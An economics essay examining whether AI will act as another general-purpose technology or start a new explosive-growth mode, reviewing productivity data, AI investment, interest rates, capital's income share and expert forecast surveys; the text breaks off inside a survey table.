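Suppose AI tripled the amount of code a company wrote, coding made up 30 percent of the cost of a release, and the amount of other work stayed the same. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and the other work were 0.5, the company could release only 25 percent more programs.

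A gap like that between code and releases would not be enough to work out the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, with no weak links, releases would also rise by 25 percent if coding made up 20 percent of the cost. And releases could catch up later, as companies reorganise the rest of their work.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, so automating it can make the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car could take over their whole job.

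### Could the last tasks go faster?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links exist but expect AI to remove them faster than Jones and Tonetti do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. But real companies would have a strong reason to aim their research at whatever was holding production back.

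*Data-Driven Automation*, a 2026 paper by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, gives this objection some theoretical support. In their model, machines improve at a task by collecting data while doing it. When tasks cannot easily replace each other, firms direct more capital to the tasks with the least data, because those are the bottlenecks. Machines therefore improve fastest at the tasks they do worst, and automation keeps spreading. If tasks could replace each other very easily, firms might instead concentrate on a few that machines already did well.

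But companies had the same incentive in the past. Elder care and construction have been expensive for decades, yet both still depend heavily on people. The historical automation rate already includes whatever past attempts to automate such work achieved. The objection would change the forecast only if AI made bottlenecks easier to solve, as well as more profitable.

Coey gives several reasons why it might. AI could help scientists combine earlier discoveries, which would raise φ, or choose better experiments, which would raise λ. Better machines could also make people more productive at the tasks they keep, which the model rules out. He suggests treating AI systems as a separate kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment. He has not built such a model, and concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than making them work.

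The blog Bayesian Investor objects more to the dates than to the model, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It argues that past automation was slow because engineers had to develop a separate machine for each task, whereas AI can now transfer what it learns from one task to another. It predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. The remaining human tasks could then be automated at nearly the same time instead of one by one.

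His main evidence is METR's finding that AI can complete ever longer tasks, but METR measured this on software, and he assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. Jones gives self-driving cars as an example of how slowly physical work can be automated. Driverless cars competed in a desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005, and more than 20 years later most cars still have human drivers. But those cars relied on software built only for driving, so their slow progress doesn't show that a robot that learns many tasks would spread as slowly.

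Bayesian Investor also expects weak links to remain after 2030, but thinks they will mostly involve things like energy instead of human labour. Companies can relieve a shortage of electricity, unlike a shortage of people, by building more power stations. Growth would then depend on how quickly they could build the stations and find the land, materials and permits for them.

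## Signs in output, productivity and prices

If machines are taking over the tasks that hold growth back, labour productivity, or output per hour worked, should be rising. If AI is another general-purpose technology, productivity growth should speed up for some years while firms learn to use it, then slow again. In a new growth mode, productivity growth would keep speeding up, because each gain in output would fund more machines and research. The two are hard to tell apart at first because productivity growth speeds up in both.

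### The boom of 1995 to 2004

The United States had a hump like this when firms adopted computers and the internet. The Federal Reserve's *Change in Output per Hour, 1948-2007* covers businesses outside farming, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) provides the last row of the table.

| Period | Growth of output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.7 |
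| 1974–1995 | 1.5 |
| 1996–2000 | 2.6 |
| 2001–2003 | 3.6 |
| 2004–2007 | 1.7 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |

From 1996 to 2004, output per hour grew by about 2.9 percent a year, nearly twice the rate of the two decades before. By the end, an hour of work produced about 13 percent more than it would have at the old rate. Growth then went back to 1.5 percent, so the boom was a level effect. (Income per person sped up by less, because it also depends on how much people work and on the rest of the economy.)

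At the end of 2003, nobody could have known from the figures that the faster productivity growth would not last. Growth had risen from 1.5 to 2.6 and then to 3.6 percent, as it might at the start of a new growth mode. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity began to accelerate in the mid-1990s*, with data up to 2006, still described the faster growth as continuing, because the average since 2000 was 2.8 percent. By the Federal Reserve's figures, growth had dropped below 2 percent in 2004.

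Several years of rising growth would therefore not be enough to show that AI had started a new growth mode. Growth would have to climb well past the rates of the early 2000s, or stay high for much longer than nine years.

### American productivity in 2026

On 5 November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to The Tribune (2026). That is how much it would grow in a year if every quarter matched this one. Output grew at a rate of 3.7 percent and hours worked at only 0.1 percent. The Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a much more ordinary figure for the full year to the third quarter.

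Yearly productivity growth is a more useful measure than quarterly growth, which jumps around. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) reported an annualised rate of 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2025, when growth over the year was only 1.9 percent. Statisticians also revise the quarterly figures, sometimes by a lot. Quartz (2026) reported that one revision cut the growth figure for the first quarter of 2026 by more than half.

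| Quarter | Earlier estimate, percent annualised | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. But 2.2 percent is the average since 1947, so growth has gone from unusually slow to normal. An hour of work now produces almost 5 percent more than it would have if growth had stayed at 1.5 percent. That gain is less than half of what the 1995–2004 boom added.

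Some of this improvement comes from a revision to hours worked. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours for 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged. The revision, together with solid growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, raised average annual productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

Growth has not been climbing from year to year. It was 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024, 2.2 percent in 2025 and 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. These figures are consistent with a modest technology boom or none, but they count against the idea that a much faster growth mode has already taken hold.

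### More equipment or better methods?

Labour productivity can rise because firms buy more equipment for each worker, which economists call capital deepening. Total factor productivity excludes that effect. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that since 2022 labour productivity has grown solidly while total factor productivity has grown only modestly. So far, heavy spending on AI seems to have given workers more tools without making the economy much more efficient.

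The Fed's economists also used a statistical model that divides the past into periods of high and low productivity growth and estimates the chance that a high-growth period is under way. With data to the end of 2025, the estimate was about 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on total factor productivity.

The lower figure is weaker evidence against a boom than it looks, because labour productivity also pulled ahead in the mid-1990s. With data only up to 1997, the model could not confirm a boom that we now know had begun. Those data had since been revised, and forecasters at the time had only rougher figures. Daly (2026) argues in *The AI Moment?* that policymakers need to look for early signs inside businesses as well as in the statistics.

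However, the model allows for only two kinds of growth, and its high-growth periods are ones like the late 1990s. Even a 99 percent probability of high growth would be evidence of another boom, not of growth that keeps rising.

### How much of the rise comes from AI?

Statisticians do not record AI separately, so economists have to estimate its contribution from related data. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) used data on software, including software research and development. They added the gains from producing software more efficiently to the gains from using more of it elsewhere in the economy, much as Crafts did for steam and electricity.

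American labour productivity grew by 0.8 percent a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 2.0 percent a year from 2017 to 2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute half of the later growth and half of the 1.2-point acceleration to software. They argue that AI is therefore already visible in the productivity statistics.

Their figures imply that software's contribution to growth rose from about 0.4 percentage points a year before 2017 to about 1.0 afterwards, and that the contribution of the rest of the economy rose by the same amount. Software's share of growth therefore stayed at about half. A general recovery from a weak period would fit these numbers at least as well as the arrival of a new technology.

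Software is also a very broad proxy for AI. The later period begins in 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so most of the software that firms bought in those seven years must have been ordinary.

Bontadini and colleagues make a stronger argument about the future. New technologies usually add little to growth at first because the industries that make them are small. Steam-engine production did not reach 4 percent of GDP until the 1860s, about a century after the technology arrived. Software production is already around 4 percent of GDP in some economies, so making it more efficient affects growth immediately.

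By one estimate, AI could raise American productivity growth by as much as 1 percentage point a year, and European growth by about 0.3 points. The gain would last as long as software production kept improving faster than the rest of the economy. It could be smaller than the gain in the 1995–2004 boom but last longer.

The recent figures can also be explained without AI having made anyone more productive, because measured productivity rises whenever output grows and hours worked do not. Employers added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2.0 million in 2024. According to The Business Times, economists think that American trade and immigration policies have reduced both the demand for workers and the supply of them, and that firms investing in AI are hiring less because they are unsure how many people they will need.

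Building AI also adds to output before anyone uses it. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That investment reflects what investors expect from AI, and it would have added as much to GDP even if the data centres had turned out to be useless.

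Comparing industries, as David and Wright did for the electrification of the 1920s, would be a better test than dividing up the national total. If AI caused the recent rise, growth should have sped up most in the industries that rely on it most.

### How many years of data it takes

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that even a large change takes time to show. The standard deviation of yearly growth, roughly the typical gap between one year's growth and the average, was about 1.2 percentage points in 2001–2007 and 1.8 points in 2021–2025, when the economy was still recovering from the pandemic. A reasonable round figure is 1.5 points.

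An average over several years varies less, because good and bad years partly cancel out. The typical error of an average over n years, called the standard error, is:

standard error = 1.5 / √n

A common rule is to take a change seriously once it is twice as large as the standard error. For a rise of d percentage points, that requires:

n = (2 × 1.5 / d)²

A one-point rise in growth therefore takes nine years to stand out. The table shows how long other cases take, rounded up to whole years.

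| Rise in the growth rate | Standard deviation of 1.2 | Standard deviation of 1.5 | Standard deviation of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 24 years | 36 years | 52 years |
| 1 point | 6 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| 2 points | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| 5 points | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

The nine-year estimate is optimistic because it assumes that economists know the old growth rate exactly. If they estimate that rate from all the data since 1947, the wait for a one-point rise is just over 10 years. If they use only 2007–2019, the wait is 36 years. Random variation could also hide a real change, so after nine years the test would detect a true one-point rise only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 18 years.

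The formula also treats each year as unrelated to the next. The average settles sooner if a bad year tends to follow an unusually good one, and later if slow or fast periods last for years.

By this test, the improvement since 2019 could easily be chance. Growth has been 0.7 percentage points faster for almost seven years, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. The internet boom raised growth by about twice as much, and it would have taken roughly five years to distinguish from chance. An AI boom that raised annual growth by one point for eight years could end before the test detected it.

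### Futures that look the same for 75 years

Much larger differences could stay hidden even longer. In Jones and Tonetti's cautious simulation, automation continues its past pattern, and the distant future depends on what happens to the last tasks people do.

| What happens to the last human tasks | Growth in the very long run |
|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them | Rises without limit |
| They become ever fewer but never disappear | Rises towards 19 percent a year |
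| 3 percent of all tasks stay human forever | Falls to 0.5 percent a year |

Jones and Tonetti call these paths "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". On all of them, growth is still only about 2.5 percent in 2075.

The paths stay close together because they differ only in how good machines become at the hardest tasks, and firms will not reach those tasks for a long time. At the past pace of automation, the human share of tasks would take about 108 years to fall from 19 to 3 percent. Automation speeds up in the simulation, so firms reach the limit sooner, but until then the limit has almost no effect on growth.

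Even the acceleration that the three paths share would be very hard to detect, because growth rises by only about half a point in fifty years. If growth kept rising at that pace, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it would take more than a hundred years of data to show that it was rising at all.

Their fast simulation is much easier to test, because growth starts at 4.2 percent instead of 2 percent, a difference that would be clear within about three years. The American economy has not followed this path so far. It could still do so if machines outside computing started to improve as quickly as computers have, and the change would soon appear in the growth figures.

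Productivity data can therefore show fairly soon whether very fast growth has begun, but they may take a decade or two to show whether AI has produced a boom like that of the 1990s. Jones and Tonetti regard their simulations as two extremes and expect a mixture, which would take longer to recognise than the fast path. If automation continues at its past pace, data from the next few decades will not show where it ends.

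Evidence about the hardest tasks to automate would be more useful for judging whether some work will always need people. A robot that could rewire an old building would barely affect GDP if it cost ten times as much as an electrician, but it would show that at least this task can be automated.

### Cheap computing and its share of income

AI will probably keep getting cheaper whichever view is right, but the two views predict different responses from buyers. If the price halves and firms buy 50 percent more AI, their spending on it falls by 25 percent, but if they buy three times as much, their spending rises by 50 percent.

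Firms would respond weakly if AI were one essential input among many, because having more of it would not make up for a shortage of the others. They would respond strongly if AI could easily replace other inputs, especially labour. In the standard equation, which Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, apply to AI, the income earned by AI relative to wages changes by this factor:

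(fall in the price of AI relative to wages)^(σ − 1)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, and a price that halves counts as a twofold fall.

| Elasticity of substitution | Price halves | Price falls to a tenth | Price falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |

Computing has behaved more like the first row. Jones points out that its price has fallen faster than its use has grown, and that it now accounts for only about 3 percent of American business income.

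A small share also limits how much a technology's improvement can add to growth. Under Hulten's rule, which Acemoglu used for his forecast, the gain is roughly the technology's share of the economy multiplied by its rate of improvement. With a 3 percent share, a technology that improves by 30 percent a year adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth. To add 10 points, its share would have to be a third of all income, leaving aside the extra investment that the gains would encourage. If AI were about to bring growth far above modern rates, its share of income should rise well above the highest share computers have reached.

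A rise in AI's share of spending would not by itself show a new growth mode, because any successful technology starts from almost nothing. Computers' share also rose until about 2000. Stronger evidence would be an AI share that kept rising for many years while AI's price fell, and that rose in ordinary industries as well as among AI developers. If the share rose and then shrank, AI would look more like computing, a cheap, widely used input that few spend much on. That could still change if AI later became able to do new kinds of work.

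Nobody can yet run this test properly. National accounts include AI within software, computing equipment and data, and Bontadini and colleagues identify several distortions in the available figures, including one caused by cloud computing. When an insurer buys servers, statisticians treat them as capital and count what they earn as capital income. When it rents the same computing power, they usually treat the rent as a running cost, like electricity, and the income appears in the cloud company's accounts. AI's share can therefore look too small in the industries that use it and too large in the industry that sells it.

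Price indexes can also miss improvements in quality. If a subscription stays at $20 a month while the AI model behind it becomes twice as useful, the price of a given amount of useful work halves, but an index that tracks the subscription price shows no change. A few very large AI developers account for most of the investment, so national averages may reflect how those companies operate rather than how the rest of the economy does.

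Bontadini and colleagues built a trial price index that adjusts for quality, and it suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years. Their estimates of how firms respond to prices are less clear-cut, and could reflect either that many firms have yet to reorganise around AI or that tasks machines cannot yet do limit what it can add. Both would hold back growth today, but firms can overcome the first by investing, while the second will last until machines can do those tasks.

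### What GDP leaves out

GDP misses some of the benefits of AI because it values most things at the price buyers pay. A free chatbot therefore adds almost nothing to GDP except any advertising income it earns. If someone uses one to write a will instead of paying a lawyer $500, the measured output of legal services falls by $500, although the person still has a will.

New products cause a similar problem. A price index can track a new drug's price once it is on sale, but it usually misses most of the benefit of the drug becoming available. Headline productivity figures also cover only the business sector, which excludes government, nonprofit organisations and households. That sector accounted for about 77 percent of American GDP in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If AI helped a state school teach better or a charity hospital treat more patients, these figures would not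 include the gain.

These gaps hide faster growth only if they keep widening. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so to hide one extra percentage point of annual growth, the uncounted benefits would have to increase by about $300 billion every year. After ten years they would be worth about $3 trillion a year, or nearly $9,000 for every American. AI might become that valuable, but even a large benefit from free chatbots would not hide faster growth if it stayed constant.

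Statisticians also missed much of the benefit of earlier inventions, such as antibiotics and electric light. Anyone who counts AI's hidden benefits has to count those of earlier inventions too, or they repeat De Long's mistake of adjusting only modern growth for new and better goods.

Measurement errors could hide a modest boom, but they could hardly hide explosive growth in physical production. If the output of goods such as houses, vehicles and electricity grew 30 percent a year, it would double in less than three years, and people could measure that without a price index. But if progress came mainly in digital services that were nearly free, GDP might barely change, however much those services improved.

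## Signs in investment, interest rates and income shares

Companies pay for data centres before anyone can use them, and interest rates depend partly on the growth investors expect. A new growth mode could therefore affect investment and interest rates before it raised output. Income might also shift early from workers to owners of capital, if firms began spending on machines what they used to spend on wages.

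### Nordhaus's six tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus began looking for such signs before today's AI existed. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether computing would soon make growth accelerate sharply. He set the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20 percent a year, lower than the 30 percent usually used for explosive growth.

In his model, growth accelerates if the elasticity of substitution between computing equipment and other inputs is above 1. In one example, labour is constant, machines improve by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent.

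The results in the table are from Nordhaus's January 2017 draft, which used American data up to about 2015.

| Test | Result | Time until singularity on trend |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Failed | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed | About 100 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Failed | – |
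| Computing and software are a rising share of capital | Passed | More than 100 years |
| Official figures are missing rapid productivity growth | Failed | – |

The failed tests have no date because those trends were not heading towards a singularity. Even in the two tests that passed, the trends were slow. Capital's share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, which would take it to 80 percent around 2100.

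These dates show where ordinary computing was heading, so they are weak evidence about machines that can do much more. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter also objected that Nordhaus relied on few years of data and a model with strong assumptions. The forum's summary lists faster wage growth as another test, but models make conflicting predictions about wages. Wages soar in Nordhaus's example because some work always needs people, but they collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios where machines can do everything.

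The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. Its 12 indicators include three of Nordhaus's tests and additions such as interest rates and electricity generation. On 1 July 2026, the Lab rated six indicators neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. It saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

The two strong ratings went to capital's share of income and to software and research as a share of business assets. Both were rising long before ChatGPT. The Lab compares recent values with what it would expect if each trend had stopped in 2010, so an indicator can get a strong rating just by rising at its old pace.

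The Lab dropped the test that compares capital with output because a new growth mode could push the ratio either way. Companies might build up equipment before it becomes very productive, which would raise the ratio. But once machines could do all the work, each one would produce far more, which would lower it. In the earlier example of an economy run by machine workers, growth above 30 percent required capital worth less than seven months of output, while Jones and Tonetti's simulations start with capital worth two and a half years of output.

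### How much investment would make sense?

If machines could soon do most work, it would be worth spending enormous sums to get them sooner. In Epoch AI's GATE model, this made it worth investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI after full automation. If $25 trillion brought full automation forward by a year, and AI then earned half of what workers earn now, the investment would pay for itself within that year.

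That is 24 percent of world output and about 65 times what the five largest American builders of AI data centres spent in 2025. Assuming that AI companies capture less of the benefit barely changed the model's figure. Adding investors who doubted that AI would ever do more than 30 percent of tasks lowered it to about 15 percent of world output, still about 40 times actual spending.

Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that robots will become cheap, or be slow to believe in something so unusual. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho took the gap as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI, but it is at least as good a reason to distrust the model.

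### Railways, telecoms and data centres

Actual spending is still very large. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Spending, $ billion | Share of American GDP | Share of American private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% | 4.3% |
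| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% | 19.2% |

These shares are approximate because the companies report worldwide spending, including on things like Amazon's warehouses, and because the total leaves out smaller data-centre owners that spent about $38 billion in 2025.

Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of American GDP in the late 1990s. AI investment was just below that level in 2025 and should be well above it in 2026. The faster productivity growth of the late 1990s did not last. At the height of Britain's railway boom in 1847, construction took roughly 7 percent of national income, yet on Philippon's figures British productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year throughout the following decades. An economy can evidently invest several percent of its income in one technology without entering a new growth mode.

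A rise in total investment would be a better sign, since a new growth mode requires the economy to put more of its output into machines or to get much more from each one. Wachter and Wachter's figures imply that private fixed investment was about 18 percent of American GDP in both 2022 and 2025. So far, AI accounts for a growing share of the country's investment, but total investment has not risen relative to output.

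### What the spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter also work backwards from the spending to the productivity gain that would justify it. They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, so the $155 billion spent in 2022 would have maintained a stock worth $620 billion. The five companies are on course to spend about $2.45 trillion between 2024 and 2027, which is enough to replace what wears out and make the stock 2.7 times as large. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so the companies must expect the AI sector's productivity to rise 2.7-fold too.

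That alone would leave GDP about 5 percent higher in 2030. To cover more ambitious forecasts, Wachter and Wachter also assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years around the end of the decade.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI investment a year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 5% | $0.4 trillion |
| Transformative | One | 20% | $1.2 trillion |
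| "Singularity" | Two | 58% | $3.2 trillion |

The last column may be the most useful for telling the two views apart. In the moderate scenario, spending falls to less than half its 2027 level even though every dollar was well spent, because the companies have finished building and only need to replace old equipment. A drop in spending after 2027 would therefore not prove that AI had failed. But if spending kept climbing into the trillions, funded by AI's own earnings, it would be hard to explain as an ordinary technology boom.

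In all three scenarios, growth rises only temporarily unless more jumps follow. Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate a 4 percent chance of another jump in each later year, which gives expected growth of about 7 percent a year in the very long run. The 50 percent chances, however, are an assumption. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions.

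The calculation also assumes the companies are right. Windfall Trust points out that they may be overbuilding, or spending to keep rivals out of a market that one firm might dominate. In either case, the true productivity gain would be smaller than 2.7-fold.

### What if it is a bubble?

In a bubble, investors pay more for an asset than its future earnings can justify, often because they expect to resell it for even more. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, argue that the risk of a bubble differs between parts of the AI industry. The chipmaker Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, so real sales support at least part of its value. Wang and Chen are more worried about privately held AI developers, software firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects.

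Internet companies were badly overvalued in the late 1990s, but the internet still became central to the economy. So a crash in AI shares would not settle whether AI was a general-purpose technology or the start of a new growth mode. It could slow AI's development in either case by making it harder to raise money.

An AI crash could leave less behind than earlier investment crashes did. Railways and fibre-optic cables stayed useful for decades after their investors had lost money. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment wears out at 25 percent a year, which would leave only about a third of today's equipment after four years without new spending.

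Short-lived equipment also has to recover its cost quickly. To cover depreciation and a 10 percent return, the equipment that the five companies plan to buy in 2026 would have to earn about $260 billion in its first year, after running costs. Whether customers pay that much is a better test than share prices, because growth can reinforce itself only if the earnings from existing machines pay for new ones.

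### Interest rates and expected growth

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Lenders then have to offer savers a higher interest rate. A standard formula is:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate (after inflation), and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. ρ (rho) measures impatience, and θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives a rate of 11 percent.

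| Expected growth | Real interest rate if θ = 0.5 | If θ = 1 | If θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI. They added that investors who feared AI might kill everyone would also have little reason to save, so rates should rise whether people expect AI to go very well or very badly. Low long-term rates would then suggest that investors expect neither outcome soon.

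Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth should raise company profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and a disaster could wipe out shareholders. Windfall Trust reports that Chow and his co-authors found a large effect of AI on interest rates but an ambiguous one on the extra return investors demand for holding shares.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. In July 2026, it rated this measure as mild evidence of a transformation, because the yield was elevated but still within its historical range. A real rate of 11 percent would be far outside that range.

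*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, tracks shorter-term movements in US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. By the formula, this implies that investors had lowered their growth forecasts or come to think extreme outcomes less likely. However, the study covers few releases, and other news also moves bond yields.

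### Why rates might not warn us

Investors could take explosive growth seriously and still barely move interest rates. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that growth immediately jumps to 10 percent a year and stays there, and otherwise expect 2 percent. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, the ten-year rate rises only from 3.0 to about 3.6 percent. If the possible jump is five years away, the rate rises only to about 3.3 percent. Interest rates change by that much for many ordinary reasons.

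Uncertainty weakens the signal further, because people save more when they cannot count on the growth. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the economy eventually grows by about 7 percent a year on average, but in rare, unpredictable jumps. With their preferred assumptions about risk, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The extra return on shares rises by about 3 points, because shares do best in the years when people are already rich.

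Interest rates also depend on who expects to benefit from AI. The formula treats everyone as one person whose income grows with the economy. If most people expected to lose their wages to AI while a few owners became very rich, many would save more, which would push rates down.

Part of the yield on government bonds compensates investors for the risk that the government will not repay in full. Faster growth makes repayment easier, so the yield could rise less than the formula predicts, or even fall. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra percentage points of growth a year would leave government debt about 45 percent lower relative to GDP after 30 years.

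Investors may also be wrong, and those who know better have little to gain by betting against them. Someone who bets on explosive growth waits years for the bet to pay off, and then gets the money when it matters least to them.

Interest rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to long-run growth. According to Klein (2026), Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh described the economy as in "a race" between AI's efficiency gains and the spending on AI, which is driving up prices "from land to laptops". If the spending outpaces the efficiency gains, inflation and interest rates could rise even if AI never makes the economy much more productive.

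Today's rates are therefore reasonable evidence that few investors are confident of explosive growth within ten years. They are much weaker evidence that few investors see a modest chance of it, and ten-year bond yields provide almost no evidence about growth after 2036.

### Who receives the income

Jones and Tonetti find that a rising capital share can mislead in both directions as a sign of a new growth mode. It seems an obvious sign because, if machines did all the work, their owners would receive all the income from production and the capital share would reach 100 percent. The table adds the capital share to the three long-run outcomes of their cautious simulation.

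| What happens to the last human tasks | Growth in the very long run | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them | Rises without limit | Rises to 100% |
| They become ever fewer but never disappear | Rises towards 19% a year | Stays near 36% |
| 3 percent of all tasks stay human forever | Falls to 0.5% a year | Falls to zero |

In the middle case, machines' share of spending stays steady because two forces cancel out. Machines take over more tasks, which raises their share. But machine work also keeps getting cheaper, and because the tasks are weak links, firms don't buy enough extra machine work to make up for the lower price. Growth still speeds up because fast-improving machines do more and more of the work. If some tasks stay human forever, machine work eventually becomes so cheap that nearly all spending goes to the people who do those tasks.

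The historical figures behind the simulation fit this pattern. By the chatbot's estimates, the share of tasks done by machines more than doubled between 1950 and 2023, but capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent, and it was 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000.

More recently, workers' share of output has been falling. The Tribune reports that labour received 53.0 percent of American business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, productivity rose by 2.1 percent and hourly pay after inflation by 1.0 percent.

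AI may have contributed to the fall in the labour share, but the fall began long before AI could have had an effect. Economists have blamed earlier technology, competition from China, the market power of large firms, weaker trade unions and changes in the workforce. Their estimates of these effects add up to several times the actual fall, so at least some of them must be too large.

Nordhaus's 2017 projection is a rough check on whether AI has sped up the shift in income from labour to capital. If labour receives 53.0 percent, the other 47.0 percent goes mostly to owners of capital. If that share rises at his rate of 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80 percent in about 70 years, or around 2096, close to the 2100 he projected. Labour's record-low share is therefore roughly in line with the trend before modern AI.

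The AI boom could also raise capital's share of income without making owners richer. Capital income includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment, so the share would rise even if AI equipment earned just enough to replace itself. AI equipment wears out fast. If the stock reached $1.67 trillion, as Wachter and Wachter's figures imply, replacing a quarter of it each year would cost about $420 billion, or more than 1 percent of American GDP.

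The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses a more specific measure. It calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. At 100 percent, machines would be making the product, its parts and the equipment behind them without any paid human work. For electronics, which includes the chips that AI runs on, this share is flat or slightly falling. That is good evidence that machines are not yet reproducing themselves, though the share might not rise much until automation is well advanced.

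### The signs compared

The table sets these signs beside productivity growth, with the most recent readings available.

| Sign | If AI is another general-purpose technology | If AI starts a new growth mode | Latest reading | How well it separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up for some years, then slows | Keeps speeding up | 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Well if growth becomes very fast, otherwise only after a decade or more |
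| AI investment | Rises, then falls once the data centres are built | Keeps rising, paid for by AI's own earnings | 1.2% of GDP in 2025, 2.4% forecast for 2026 | Poorly during the build-out, better afterwards |
| All private investment | Stays at a similar share of GDP | Rises, unless each machine produces much more | About 18% of GDP in 2025, as in 2022 | Fairly well |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Changes little | Rises sharply if investors expect fast growth within ten years | Elevated, but within its historical range | Well if very high, poorly if normal |
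| Capital share of business income | Stable or slowly rising | Approaches 100% under full automation, but can stay stable while growth accelerates | About 47% in the third quarter of 2026 | Poorly until it is far above its old trend |
| Capital share along the electronics supply chain | Stays well below 100% | Approaches 100% if machines build machines | Flat or slightly falling in July 2026 | Well, but perhaps late |

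## What economists and forecasters expect, and why they disagree

Interest rates and share prices depend on expectations about AI, but also on many other things. Karger and colleagues asked people directly what they expect. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public.

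Experts spent eight hours on the survey on average and earned $100 an hour, so their answers were carefully considered. But only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for this barely changed the results. Only two of them came from the survey's list of well-known economists.

### Three speeds of AI progress

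Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030 and asked how likely each was.

| Scenario | Software | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
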